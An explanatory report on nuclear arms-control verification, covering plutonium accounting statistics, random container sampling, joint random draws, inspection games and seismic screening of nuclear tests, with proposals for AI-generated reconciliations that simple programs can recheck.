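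In a store of sealed fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero, and any other figure indicates a mistake or a missing item. With liquids and powders, MUF is almost never exactly zero, and it can be negative, which means an apparent gain of material. British practice reverses the sign, so a negative figure means an apparent loss, according to Hansard (2004), the record of the British parliament. Two states that wrote their checkers separately could easily misread each other's figures because of this difference.

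The IAEA measures losses in significant quantities. One significant quantity is roughly the amount with which a state might be able to make a bomb, allowing for waste in manufacture. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* (Lyman, 2005) gives the agency's deadlines for detecting the loss of one significant quantity as one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for material still inside used fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. The agency can extend these deadlines for states where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear activity. Even the one-month deadline is longer than the one to three weeks in which the IAEA estimates a well-prepared state could turn plutonium powder into metal bomb parts.

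### Sums, signatures and matching records

A program can determine whether the sums are right, whether each entry carries a valid signature, and whether anyone has altered an entry since. It can also match the sending plant's record of a shipment with the receiving plant's, though this is difficult. *Transit Matching Blockchain Prototype* (Frazar, Joslyn and colleagues, 2019) reports that the IAEA's software matched 95% of reports on domestic transfers but only 25% of those on foreign transfers, and that analysts matched the rest by hand.

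Shipments can be hard to match to recorded batches because a recipient may split a shipment into several batches or combine several shipments into one. If a shipment could correspond to any five of 40 recorded batches, there are 658,008 possible combinations. An AI model could search for the right one, and the checker would only have to add five weights and compare the total with the shipment's weight.

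The weights will rarely agree exactly. Frazar and colleagues' prototype gives each proposed match a score from 0 to 1, with deductions for differences in mass, date and number of items. Experts decide how large the deductions are and which differences to ignore. The two states would have to include those settings in the specification, because almost anything would match if the tolerances were loose enough.

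Several groups have tried keeping such records on a shared ledger, where each participant holds a copy and the entries are chained together like those in a warhead passport. The Stimson Center, an American research institute, built one called SLAFKA with Finland's nuclear regulator and the University of New South Wales, and launched it in 2020 as a demonstration with fictional companies. In SLAFKA, a plant that receives a batch can accept it but can't change its recorded weight. If the plant's own scale gives a different figure, the plant has to enter a separate remeasurement, so the discrepancy stays visible. Any change to a batch also clears the mark showing that inspectors have verified it, and only a regulator can restore that mark.

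Inspectors could see changes as operators enter them, instead of waiting 30 to 60 days for a report. They could also all work from the same balances. At the time, the Finnish regulator, Euratom and the IAEA did not compare the balances in their databases, so an error could persist for years. Records are particularly important in Finland because it plans to bury used fuel more than 400 metres underground, where nobody will be able to measure it again.

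SLAFKA's designers concede that putting wrong data on a ledger does not correct it. Their prototype also let each participant's own computer approve its entries, so a dishonest operator could in theory have approved an invalid one. A treaty version would need the other state's checker to approve each entry too. The prototype from Frazar and colleagues could find matches only if states could read one another's records, which real states would refuse to allow. Zero-knowledge proofs might remove the need for this access. Capacity does not seem to be an obstacle. Sandia National Laboratories simulated a ledger of 75,000 uranium cylinders at 11 facilities and found that it could easily handle about 150,000 shipments a year.

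Frazar and colleagues admit that ordinary software could provide the faster matching and the scores. Only the tamper-evident history needs a shared ledger.

### How much plutonium the errors can cover

Whether an MUF of 20 kg matters depends on how accurate the measurements are, and arithmetic alone can't settle that. If the errors in the four terms are independent, their squares add up, whether the term itself is added or subtracted:

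σ²(MUF) = σ²(opening) + σ²(receipts) + σ²(shipments) + σ²(closing)

Here σ is the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely results scatter. With errors of 2, 60, 53 and 2 kg, the sum of the squares is 6,417, and its square root is about 80 kg. (If the same scale weighs both receipts and shipments, part of its error cancels out, and the formula needs another term.)

Most of the uncertainty in a material account comes from systematic errors, which stay the same from one measurement to the next. Suppose a plant receives 8,000 kg of plutonium in 400 batches of 20 kg and measures each with an error of 1%, or 0.2 kg. If the errors are random, they partly cancel, and the error in the total is only 0.2 × √400 = 4 kg. If the scale is miscalibrated and always reads 1% high, the total is off by 80 kg. Weighing each batch again on the same scale reduces the random error but not the systematic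 one.

For plutonium reprocessing, the IAEA's glossary gives an expected uncertainty of 1% for the whole balance. The agency set this value in the 1970s from operating experience and still listed it in 2022. For a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, σ is 80 kg. If inspectors accept a false alarm in 5% of years with no loss, they have to set the alarm threshold at 1.645 × 80 = 132 kg. A real loss of 132 kg would trigger the alarm only half the time, because measurement errors are as likely to lower the measured figure as to raise it. For a 95% chance of detection, the loss has to be about twice the threshold, or 263 kg, which is some 33 significant quantities. A theft of 8 kg would have about a 6% chance of triggering the alarm, compared with 5% if nothing had been taken.

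Lyman reports a similar figure, 246 kg, which Marvin Miller of MIT calculated in 1990 for the large plant then planned at Rokkasho in Japan. Lyman thinks governments should tolerate more false alarms, as airline passengers do at security checks. But with false alarms in one year out of five, the loss that inspectors would detect 95% of the time is still 199 kg.

### Monthly balances and slow losses

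Closing the books more often helps a great deal against a sudden theft, because less plutonium passes through in each period.

| Balance | Plutonium handled | σ | Alarm set at | Loss detected 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 132 kg | 263 kg |
| Monthly | 667 kg | 6.7 kg | 11 kg | 22 kg |
| Weekly | 154 kg | 1.5 kg | 2.5 kg | 5.1 kg |

These figures make shorter periods look better than they are, because they leave out the error in measuring what is inside the plant at the start and end of each period. That error doesn't shrink with the period. Twelve monthly tests with a 5% false alarm rate each would also produce at least one false alarm in 46% of years. Reducing that to 5% of years raises the monthly threshold to about 17.5 kg and the loss detected 95% of the time to about 28.5 kg.

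Lyman points out that cleaning out a large plant and measuring its contents takes about a week, so a plant that did this for a weekly balance would never run. Operators can instead estimate the material inside working equipment, a method called near-real-time accountancy. Its value depends on how good those estimates are.

A thief could take 8 kg over a year at 0.67 kg a month, a tenth of the monthly σ. Inspectors can add up the twelve balances, but the uncertainty in the total again depends on the kind of error. If each month's error is independent, σ for the year is about 23 kg. If one badly calibrated instrument causes the same error every month, σ is 80 kg, and balancing monthly has not helped.

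Sequential tests look for small, recurring losses. A common one, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) test, subtracts a fixed allowance from each month's MUF and adds the result to a running total, which resets to zero if it turns negative. Suppose the allowance is 3 kg, the alarm is set at 30 kg, and the MUFs for six months are 9, 8, 10, 7, 10 and 9 kg. None reaches the single-month threshold of 11 kg, but the running total goes 6, 11, 18, 22, 29, 35 and sets off the alarm in the sixth month. Theft of about 9 kg a month would produce figures like these, but so would an instrument that reads 1.3% too high, and the test can't distinguish the two.

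Data on power use and shipment times can also help detect cheating. Yılmaz, Hou and Hero (2016), in *Online Diversion Detection in Nuclear Fuel Cycles via Multimodal Observations*, simulated a uranium enrichment plant that secretly made 1 kg of bomb-grade uranium during about one in five shipments, running at slightly higher power to hide it. A CUSUM that analysed power use and the time between shipments together was the only one of four tests to detect the cheating without a long delay. But it needed a baseline from 1,000 shipments known to be honest. If a host state had cheated from the first day, the baseline would have included the cheating.

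### Discrepancies in Japan and Britain

In January 2003 Japanese government scientists reported that the Tokai reprocessing plant had extracted 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than it should have. Three months later the government reduced the gap to 59 kg. According to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003), the government attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 29 kg to radioactive decay and 12 kg to discarded fuel tubes. The IAEA's own samples of the waste had differed from the operator's declarations, and the agency had given Japan the results in 1998. According to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*, the agency remained confident that nobody had diverted any plutonium. Lyman wondered how Japan had arrived at such precise figures for material so hard to measure. The remaining 59 kg is more than seven significant quantities,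 but only about 0.8% of the plutonium involved.

At a fuel factory on the same site, plutonium powder stuck to the insides of the sealed cabinets where staff handled it. By 1994 MUF had reached about 69 kg. The operator could measure the powder in place, but the uncertainty of about 15%, or some 10 kg, was too large to rule out the loss of a significant quantity. Lyman recounts that the IAEA wanted the cabinets cut open and that the operator resisted until a campaign group made the discrepancy public. After a $100 million clean-out, the operator announced in November 1996 that MUF was below 10 kg.

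Britain's Sellafield site reported 29.6 kg of plutonium as material unaccounted for (MUF) in February 2005. The authorities replied that the figure was within international standards for such plants and that there was no evidence of a real loss, according to The Irish Times' *'Missing' Sellafield plutonium is auditing error, says UK*. Both statements could be true even if plutonium had been stolen.

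Within months, an undoubted loss came to light at Thorp, a reprocessing plant on the same site, where a pipe had been leaking into a sealed concrete cell. The U.S. Department of Energy dates the first sign to July and August 2004, when the difference between what had entered the plant and what staff had measured fell slightly outside the normal range. The trade magazine Modern Power Systems gives the difference as 0.59%, against a tolerance of 0.45%. In March 2005 it reached 3%. Staff confirmed the figure but attributed it to the complexity of that batch of fuel, and the plant kept running. It shut down only in April, after readings of 3.9% and 9%. World Nuclear News' *Thorp report calls for sustained excellence* reports that 83,000 litres of liquid had escaped by then, containing about 160 kg of plutonium.

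No material was stolen, and the leak did show up in the accounts. But twenty significant quantities of nuclear material leaked from the pipes while people who had no wish to hide a loss found an innocent explanation for the numbers.

### Explanations that a checker can recompute

Much recent machine learning for safeguards looks for unusual patterns in sensor data. *Using machine learning to automate seismoacoustic process monitoring*, a study from February 2026, describes an attempt to use sound and vibrations to track a machine that chops up nuclear fuel.

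The best models in that study had a precision of 53% to 69% on sensors that were new to them, so about a third to a half of their detections were wrong. *Autonomous anomaly detection of proliferation in the AGN-201* (2024) had more success detecting deliberate disturbances in a reactor, but proposes its method as a supplement to physics-based models. An alarm from such a system is a good reason to investigate, but it is not a certificate, because the other state can't recompute it without trusting the model.

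A large AI model could explain a discrepancy in a form that others can check. It would go through years of readings and produce a reconciliation, which is a list of proposed corrections, each tied to signed records. The checker would confirm that the records exist, redo the arithmetic, make sure that no correction counts the same plutonium twice, and test the remaining material unaccounted for (MUF).

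A program could check only part of Tokai's three corrections. It could confirm that 206 − 106 − 29 − 12 = 59. It could also recompute the decay from plutonium-241's half-life of 14.35 years, over which 10 kg loses about 3.8 kg in the first ten years, but it would need a trustworthy measurement of the initial amount of plutonium-241. The waste figure depends on samples from the tanks, and the Japanese government said only that the 12 kg was "probably" in the fuel tubes. A program can't make either figure more certain without new measurements.

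The statistical tests are easy to share. *MPACT Safeguards Modeling*, by Shoman, Taconi and colleagues, describes a 2025 update to MAPIT, a toolkit that calculates material unaccounted for (MUF) and its uncertainty. Sandia National Laboratories calls MAPIT the only open-source software for such analyses. Both states could run it on the same data and get the same answer, provided they agreed on the version and the measurement errors to assume.

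A host state could cheat by overstating those assumed errors. Suppose 200 kg, or 25 significant quantities, has gone missing from the 8,000 kg plant. With an uncertainty of 1%, the alarm threshold is 132 kg, so the alarm goes off. If the host uses its model to argue that the uncertainty was really 1.6% that year, the threshold rises to 211 kg. The missing material then passes as an acceptable MUF, even though every calculation in the certificate is correct.

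A subtler generator would spread the loss over many small corrections. Suppose 40 instruments each measure 200 kg a year with a calibration uncertainty of 1%, or 2 kg. Adjusting each by 2 kg is within its uncertainty, but if all the adjustments go the same way, they account for 80 kg of missing material. Independent errors would typically add up to only about 13 kg, so the checker should test the corrections together as well as one by one. The host might then reply that all 40 instruments had used the same faulty reference sample, which could well be true, so someone would have to test the sample. The IAEA also warns of "MUF tuners", entries for waste or decay that an operator can adjust to get the MUF it wants if nobody verifies them.

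The best protection is for the two states to agree on a fixed error model before the year begins. They could start from the IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials*, seal the raw readings as the instruments produce them, and accept a later correction only if an independent measurement supports it. Inspectors would still have to remeasure some containers, and the accounts could not be used to detect plutonium that was never recorded.

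Even then, the certificate would show only that MUF was below an agreed threshold under an agreed error model. In the yearly example, the accounts would still pass about 94% of the time after a theft of 8 kg. A strict model would also sometimes fail a plant where nothing had been stolen, because its instruments had performed worse than expected. The host would then have to open up its equipment and measure again, as the fuel factory at Tokai did. The treaty should settle in advance who can demand this and who pays for it.

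## Random inspections as certificates with a known error rate

Remeasuring every container in a plutonium store takes a long time, so inspectors usually measure a random sample. If the measurements match the host state's list of containers and contents, they can support a claim about the whole store, provided that the host fixed the list before anyone chose the sample. Otherwise, the host could correct the entries for the chosen containers. It could also refill those containers if it were still able to move plutonium. If the host can do neither, the measurements serve as a certificate, and inspectors can calculate how likely they are to accept a false one.

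### The chance of missing every empty container

Suppose the list has N containers, the host has secretly emptied D of them, and inspectors open n at random. The first empty container escapes the sample with probability (N − n)/N. If it does, the next one escapes with probability (N − n − 1)/(N − 1), and so on for all D. When D is small compared with N − n, each fraction is close to 1 − n/N, so the chance of missing all D containers is about

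β = (1 − n/N)^D.

Solving for n gives the formula with which the IAEA plans its samples:

n = N(1 − β^(1/D)).

Suppose a store holds 1,000 containers with 0.5 kg of plutonium in each. A thief who wants 8 kg, one significant quantity, has to empty 16 of them. If inspectors accept a 10% chance of missing all 16, the formula gives 134.04 checks, which the agency rounds up to 135. Multiplying the exact fractions gives 134. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that the exact answer is never more than three below the agency's figure in cases that matter for safeguards. The agency also uses detection probabilities of 50% and 20%, for which 43 and 14 checks would be enough.

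The 90% is the chance that inspectors would have found a theft of that size, not the chance that the store is complete after a clean sample. If inspectors had put the chance of such a theft at 20% beforehand, a clean sample would lower it to about 2.4%.

Small violations are much harder to find. To have a 90% chance of finding a single empty container, inspectors would have to open 900 of the 1,000. Sampling therefore suits plutonium stores better than warheads, because one missing warhead can matter a great deal.

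The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit but provides no inspections. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (Huber, 2026) simulated inspector satellites that would fire high-energy photons at other satellites and look for neutrons from a hidden warhead. If they checked a random tenth of 7,852 Starlink satellites, each hidden warhead would have a 10% chance of being in the sample and, if sampled, a 90% chance of being detected. The inspectors would therefore have a 9% chance of exposing a state that had hidden one warhead, and a 37% chance if it had hidden five. Checking the whole fleet within five years would take 69 inspector satellites instead of 17.

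### Many small thefts

A thief could instead take a tenth of the plutonium from each of 160 containers. This makes D ten times larger, so the formula gives only 15 checks. But a container that still holds 0.45 kg would give a normal reading on a simple radiation detector, so inspectors need an instrument that can detect a 10% shortfall.

| How the thief takes 8 kg | Containers affected | Checks for 90% detection | Shortfall to notice |
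|---|---|---|---|
| Empties containers | 16 | 135 | 100% |
| Takes half of each | 32 | 70 | 50% |
| Takes a tenth of each | 160 | 15 | 10% |
| Takes a little from all | 1,000 | 1 | 1.6% |

According to Nuclear Engineering International, instruments that leave the material intact measure it with an uncertainty of 1% to 10%, while laboratory analysis of samples achieves 0.1% to 1%. If an instrument has an uncertainty of 5%, inspectors might ignore any shortfall below 15%, three times the uncertainty, to avoid constant false alarms. They would then detect only about 16% of the containers with a tenth of their material missing, and would need about 90 checks instead of 15.

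Inspectors don't know which method a thief has used, so they might make 135 quick checks for empty containers and measure 15 of the same containers carefully. A thief who knew this plan could take half the plutonium from each of 32 containers. If the quick detector recognises only empty containers, the 15 careful measurements would miss all 32 about 61% of the time. The IAEA therefore plans for large, medium and very small shortfalls, and may divide one sample among three methods of measurement. Its formula still assumes that every container holds the same amount. *An innovative training course on sampling plans using virtual reality* (2022) notes that calculations of detection probability also rely on assumptions such as equal thefts from each affected container, though a real thief can mix large thefts with small ones.

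### Drawing the sample together

If the host knew in advance which 135 containers inspectors would open, it could empty the other 865, which hold 432.5 kg, or 54 significant quantities. An inspecting state that could influence the draw might use supposedly random visits to enter buildings that interest its intelligence service.

Two states that distrust each other can still draw a fair sample of containers, numbered from 0 to 999 for example, by using commitments. A commitment is a sealed value that fixes a number without revealing it.

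1. The host secretly picks a number, say 618, and the inspecting state picks another, say 845.
2. Each sends the other a commitment to its number.
3. When both commitments have arrived, the two states reveal their numbers, and each checks the other's against the commitment.
4. They add the numbers and keep the last three digits. Here the sum is 1,463, so inspectors open container 463.

If either state picked its number at random, every container is equally likely to be selected, because the other state had to choose without knowing that number. Each state therefore only has to trust its own source of random numbers. To sample 135 containers, the two states can generate one very long number this way and use an agreed program to turn it into a list.

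Without commitments, the state that announces its number second controls the result. If the inspecting state announced 845 first, a host that wanted inspectors to open container 12 would answer 167. Commitments don't help a state whose numbers are predictable. If its random number generator is seeded with the time of day, a rival's AI might work out the next number and choose its own accordingly. Language models are also a poor source of random numbers because they produce some numbers more often than others.

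The state that reveals its number last knows the result before the other does, so it could pretend its computer had failed and ask for a new draw. A host with 16 empty containers has about a 10% chance of a harmless sample in each draw. Its chance of getting at least one rises to 19% with two draws and 65% with ten. The treaty should count a host's refusal to reveal its number as a failed inspection.

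### Empty silos without a treaty partner

A state that wants to show restraint on its own has no other party to draw random numbers with. *Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025), a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, proposes that the state use a public source of random numbers instead.

In one example, a state with 300 missile silos promises to keep missiles in no more than 100 of them. It publishes the locations of all 300, writes a secret list of 200 empty silos, and publishes a commitment to each line of that list. Every six months, it has to show publicly that a randomly chosen silo from the secret list is empty.

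The day before the demonstration, the state takes a 512-bit number from a service at the University of Chile, which generates its numbers partly from earthquake signals and data on public transport in Santiago. A lottery such as EuroMillions would also work. Two parts of the number each select a line from 1 to 200, in this example lines 142 and 138. The state reveals both lines, which name silos E-15 and D-96, and anyone can check them against the published commitments. The last bit of the number then determines which of the two silos the state must open, in this case D-96.

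Commercial satellites can photograph the open silo, but even a sharp image may not show whether a missile is inside, so the state might have to light the shaft. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, but their images are harder to interpret. The open lid may be enough evidence, since a state is very unlikely to leave a nuclear missile exposed to the weather for long. The state could also broadcast the opening live, with a radio programme in the background to prove the time, and leave a painted pattern beside the silo for satellites to photograph later. But it could fake the broadcast with an AI video model, and the pattern would show only that somebody had been there.

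Suppose the state has 150 missiles in its silos instead of 100. If its list names 200 different silos, 50 of those silos contain missiles, and each demonstration has a 25% chance of selecting one. After eight demonstrations, which take four years, the chance of exposure reaches 90%. With only ten extra missiles, reaching 90% would take more than 22 years. The state could remove the 50 extra missiles before each demonstration and put them back afterwards, but Patton and Podvig think other countries would probably notice 100 such operations every six months.

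They also think a day's notice is too short for the state to empty the selected silo. But they estimate that removing the warheads takes at least several hours and removing the missile several more, so a practised crew might manage both within a day, and shorter notice would be safer.

The state could also list some silos twice. If it listed 100 empty silos once and another 50 twice, all 200 lines would be true, but only 150 silos would be empty. Patton and Podvig have the state reveal two lines to catch such duplicates, but they concede that the chance of finding one is small. Here it would be about one in 400 per demonstration. A zero-knowledge proof that all 200 lines name different silos would rule out duplicates.

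The scheme reveals little, since after ten years the state would have opened only 20 silos and named up to 20 more as empty. Patton and Podvig suggest that China could use it to show that most of its roughly 350 new silos are empty. Outside experts estimated that only about 30 held missiles. Patton and Podvig also outline a field test, ideally in one of the 50 American silos without a missile. The idea of sampling silos is older than this scheme. When the United States was considering hiding its MX missiles among thousands of shelters, Berinati and Henry (1980), in *A Comparison of the Characteristics of Three Sampling Schemes*, studied how inspectors might choose which shelters to check.

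### Violators who respond to the scheme

Game theory deals directly with opponents like the thief who studied the inspectors' plan before taking half the plutonium from 32 containers. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, Dresher asked how inspectors should spread a fixed number of inspections over a series of items or events. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces how this work on arms control in the 1960s grew into a special area of game theory, with uses in auditing and environmental control.

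A small example shows why a violator's response matters. An agreement runs for two months and allows one inspection. The host can cheat once, and inspectors catch it only if they come in the same month. The host scores 1 if it cheats without being caught, −1 if inspectors catch it, and 0 if it complies.

If the inspectors toss a coin to choose the month, the host should wait. Half the time, it will see them use up their inspection in the first month, and it can then cheat safely in the second. Otherwise it complies, so its average score is 1/2. The inspectors do better if they come in the first month with probability 1/3 and in the second with probability 2/3. The host then averages 1/3 whether it cheats at once or waits.

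*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) solves the game for any number of periods and inspections. With one inspection in twelve months and the same scores, inspectors should visit in the last month with probability 2/13 and in each of the other months with probability 1/13. The best probabilities stay the same if the host plans several violations, even when inspectors can't tell whether earlier ones succeeded.

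Inspectors gain by announcing these probabilities and binding themselves to them, while keeping the dates secret. In von Stengel's version of the game, the host then complies as long as any inspections remain, whereas without the announcement it would sometimes risk a violation. Compliance is also better for the inspecting state, because even a detected violation means that the agreement has failed. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) likewise describes the ideal scheme as one that induces the host to obey the rules. Cheating is worthwhile only if the gain is more than nine times the penalty when the chance of detection is 90%, but this threshold falls to a quarter of the penalty when the chance is 20%.

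New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year. A host that had received its eighteenth inspection in October knew there would be no more until the next year's quota began, though satellite monitoring continued. A treaty could instead set an 18-in-52 chance of an inspection each week and have the two states draw the result together. The host would never know that the year's inspections were over, but it would have to accept a number of inspections that varied from year to year, usually between 11 and 25.

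A quota of 18 is also a small sample. The invented data exchange for New START had 616 deployed missiles. Suppose the host put too many warheads on 60 of them, and inspectors counted the warheads on one randomly chosen missile on each visit. They would have an 85% chance of finding at least one overloaded missile within a year. If the host overloaded only ten missiles, the chance would be 26%.

### Proofs that a checker can sample

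Mathematical proofs can also be sampled, but only in a special format. A few random checks will probably miss one false step in an ordinary proof, just as they would probably miss one empty container in a store. A probabilistically checkable proof spreads every error so widely that a few random checks are likely to find it. Computer scientists showed in 1992 that any ordinary proof can be rewritten in this format, and that the number of places a checker must read does not grow with the proof's length.

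Polynomials, which zero-knowledge proofs also use, can spread an error in this way. Suppose three containers should each hold 5 units. The simplest curve through the points (1, 5), (2, 5) and (3, 5) is a flat line, so a table of its heights from x = 1 to x = 100 contains only fives. If the third container holds 4 units, the curve becomes

5 − (x − 1)(x − 2)/2.

The curve's height is 2 at x = 4 and −1 at x = 5, and it meets the flat line only at x = 1 and x = 2. Changing one container alters 98 of the 100 entries, so reading one entry at random has a 98% chance of revealing the change. A real checker must also test whether the entries lie on such a curve, since a cheat could fill the table with any numbers.

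Proof systems built only from hash functions use this method. The host seals the table in a Merkle tree, and a hash of the root determines which entries the host must open. A forger can privately try one table after another until the hash selects harmless entries, so designers aim for an error rate of around one in 2^128. An error rate of 10% may be acceptable for a plutonium store but would be useless in these proof systems.

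A host can encode its records in this way, but not its plutonium. Emptying container 3 doesn't change the other 999, so inspectors still need their 135 checks to compare the records with the store. They could weigh all the containers together so that a theft from any of them affects the result, but the total would be only 1.6% too low, and the thief could make up the difference with lead. A sample drawn from the host's list also can't include a container that the host left off it.

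## Telling nuclear tests from earthquakes

An underground nuclear test shakes the ground even if the state that conducts it never declares it. The waves reach instruments in other countries, so rivals can sometimes detect the violation without entering the state. But earthquakes, mine collapses and quarry blasts also shake the ground, and they are far more common.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization in Vienna runs the network that records these waves. CTBTO (2026) counts 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337. About half of the planned facilities are seismic stations. The rest record sound in the oceans and the air or sample the air for radioactive material.

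### From ground motion to a listed event

Because the ground is never completely still, a station's software compares the average motion over a short window with the average over a longer one and registers an arrival when the ratio passes a set threshold. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, explains why many stations use an array of sensors instead of one. When the software adds the sensors' records together, a real wave grows faster than the noise. In theory, 16 sensors can detect a wave a quarter as strong as the weakest wave one sensor could detect, though the gain is smaller in practice.

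The next step is to group arrivals that came from the same event. *Influence of Event Definition Criteria (EDC) on IDC SHI products* (2025) describes two programs that the organisation runs side by side for this. The older one searches the globe for places and times that would account for the arrivals. The newer one, NET-VISA, uses Bayesian statistics to look for the set of events that best explains everything the stations recorded. It combines estimates of how often events occur in each region, how waves travel, how likely each station is to detect them and how often noise causes a false arrival. The organisation plans to make NET-VISA its main program.

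Graham and Le Bras report in *Twenty years of IDC Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB) statistics* that the first automatic list appears an hour and a half after the event and a second list after four hours. Analysts then correct the results and search for events that the software missed. Kitov estimates that only about 60% of the events in the final bulletin began as automatic detections. In 2024 analysts located 47,553 events, of which 34,849 met the criteria for the official bulletin.

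Software locates an event using the speeds of different seismic waves. P waves squeeze and stretch the rock along their path and arrive first. S waves shake it sideways and travel more slowly. If P waves move at 6 km a second and S waves at 3.5, a gap of 50 seconds between their arrivals puts the source 420 km away. If the P waves moved at 6.2 km a second instead, the source is 402 km away. The stations measured the gap, but the speeds come from a model of the Earth that seismologists fitted to earlier events.

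Depth is harder to determine, because a deeper source and a slightly different starting time can produce nearly the same arrival times at distant stations. Rozhkov, Stachnik and colleagues (2015) note that many events in the bulletin therefore have their depth fixed at the surface. A reliable depth would immediately rule out a nuclear test for many events, since nobody can set off a bomb as deep as most earthquakes occur.

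### How an explosion shakes the ground

An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outwards in all directions within a fraction of a second. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other along a fault, usually over a larger area and for longer. An explosion therefore produces strong P waves for its size but weak surface waves, which roll slowly along the Earth's outer layers. Seismologists compare the body-wave magnitude, mb, measured from P waves with periods of about one second, with the surface-wave magnitude, Ms, measured from surface waves with periods of about 20 seconds. If mb is much larger than Ms, they have reason to suspect an explosion.

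Small events often produce surface waves too weak to measure. Analysts can then compare P waves with S waves at stations within a few hundred or a couple of thousand kilometres. The sliding rock in an earthquake produces strong S waves, while an ideal explosion would produce none. Real explosions produce some because the rock around them is uneven and cracks. Regions also differ in how much they absorb S waves.

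Analysts can also try to reconstruct how the rock at the source moved. In *Seismic source characterization and screening for three mining events*, Alvizuri, Kvaerna and Dando (2023) choose a possible motion, calculate the records it would produce at each station, compare these with the real records and repeat this 40 million times. For North Korea's six nuclear tests, the best fits all had a strong outward push. A smaller event eight minutes after the last test was consistent with a collapse, and two South Korean earthquakes showed almost no change in volume.

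None of these differences is reliable in every case. Ogden, Selby and colleagues (2025), in *Calculating Full Moment Tensor Solutions using Earthquake and Announced Nuclear Test Datasets*, warn that shallow earthquakes in which one block of rock rides up over another can look very much like explosions. Their body-wave and surface-wave magnitudes may differ by as much as an explosion's, and distant stations may likewise register an initial upward push. One example they give is an earthquake near China's Lop Nor test site that was hard to identify using the usual criteria.

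### The organisation's screening rule

The organisation already runs a small program that sorts events. Villagrán, Mialle and Graham, in *Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB*, print its code, which is only a few lines long. It gives an event a score for each criterion it can compute, such as depth or the two magnitudes, and a score above zero means that the event does not look like an explosion. It then works through four cases:

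1. If mb is below 3.5, the event is "not considered".
2. If there are no scores, the data are "insufficient".
3. If any score is above zero, the event is "screened out" as natural or otherwise non-nuclear.
4. Any other event is "not screened out".

For the two magnitudes, Alvizuri and colleagues give the condition for screening an event out as

mb − Ms + 1.96σ < 0.64,

where σ is the uncertainty in the difference. An event at a mine in north-western Russia had an mb of 4.0 and an Ms of 3.6. The difference is 0.4, so the program could screen it out if σ was below about 0.12, and it did. For an event of mb 4.0 at a limestone mine in Tennessee, no station measured Ms, so the data were insufficient. An event at the Kiruna iron mine in Sweden had an mb of 4.7 and an Ms of 3.9. Its difference of 0.8 is over the line whatever the uncertainty, so it was not screened out. The reconstruction of its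 source fitted a collapse.

"Not screened out" therefore does not mean "nuclear". In 2024 the rule left 14.4% of the events in the bulletin, about 5,000, in this category. A further 37.7% were too small to consider, and 18% had insufficient data.

A treaty would need to address the third case, because one positive score is enough to screen out an event. If an error in the depth estimate puts an explosion far underground, the program screens it out whatever its magnitudes. Because of this kind of risk, the organisation's program no longer uses the score for the ratio of P to S waves, though it still computes it. A committee of member states decided that using the score made screening out a real explosion more likely. States also seem to take little interest in the screening results. Villagrán and colleagues count 117 subscriptions to the full bulletin and 15 to the screened one.

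### From magnitude to yield

Seismologists often estimate the yield of an underground explosion, Y, in kilotons of TNT, with a formula fitted to Soviet tests in hard rock in eastern Kazakhstan:

mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y.

For magnitude 4.0, log Y is (4.0 − 4.45)/0.75 = −0.6, so Y is about 0.25 kilotons, or 250 tonnes. The organisation says its network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, which corresponds to magnitude 4.2.

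Both numbers in the formula depend on the rock. The hot rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs more of the waves, so the constant there is about 0.4 lower. A magnitude of 6.05 means 136 kilotons with a constant of 4.45 and 464 kilotons with 4.05. That difference mattered a great deal under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited American and Soviet tests to 150 kilotons. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German foreign policy institute SWP, recounts that accusations of cheating helped delay the treaty's entry into force until 1990. Part of the argument was over how to correct for the difference between the two test sites.

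A state can also weaken the signal by setting off the bomb in a large cavity, which is called decoupling. A bomb buried in solid rock crushes the rock around it and pushes it outwards, but in a cavity the pressure drops before it reaches the walls, so they flex more and break less. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites a 2012 report by the U.S. National Academies, which found that the largest reduction on record was a factor of 70, in salt, and expected a factor of 20 to 40 in other rock.

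| Explosion of 1 kiloton | Apparent yield | mb |
|---|---|---|
| In solid rock | 1,000 tonnes | 4.45 |
| In a rock cavity, factor 20 | 50 tonnes | 3.47 |
| In a rock cavity, factor 40 | 25 tonnes | 3.25 |
| In a salt cavity, factor 70 | 14 tonnes | 3.07 |

All three hidden explosions fall below magnitude 3.5, so the screening rule would not apply to them. But the cavity is hard to make. Kitov gives a radius of about 20 metres for a 1-kiloton explosion, which means removing some 33,500 cubic metres of rock without anyone noticing. A long tunnel is easier to dig but reduces the signal only by a factor of 5 to 10. Radioactive gas may also leak through cracks. The National Academies thought uncertainty about the size of the reduction would be a serious technical problem.

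On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve its detection of small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026). Trevithick (2026) reports in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the explosion took place in a tunnel and imitated a decoupled nuclear test.

### What an AI could propose and a program recompute

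Finding a few faint arrivals from the same event in months of noisy records takes a lot of work, but checking a proposed event takes little. An AI model could submit a list of stations and arrival times, a location, a depth and the two magnitudes, with references to the signed recordings, and a small program would redo the calculations.

| Step | What the program recomputes | What people fitted to earlier events |
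|---|---|---|
| Arrivals | Ratio of short to long averages | Threshold for an arrival |
| Location and depth | Gap between predicted and recorded times | Wave speeds in the Earth |
| Magnitudes | Wave heights and periods | Loss of strength with distance |
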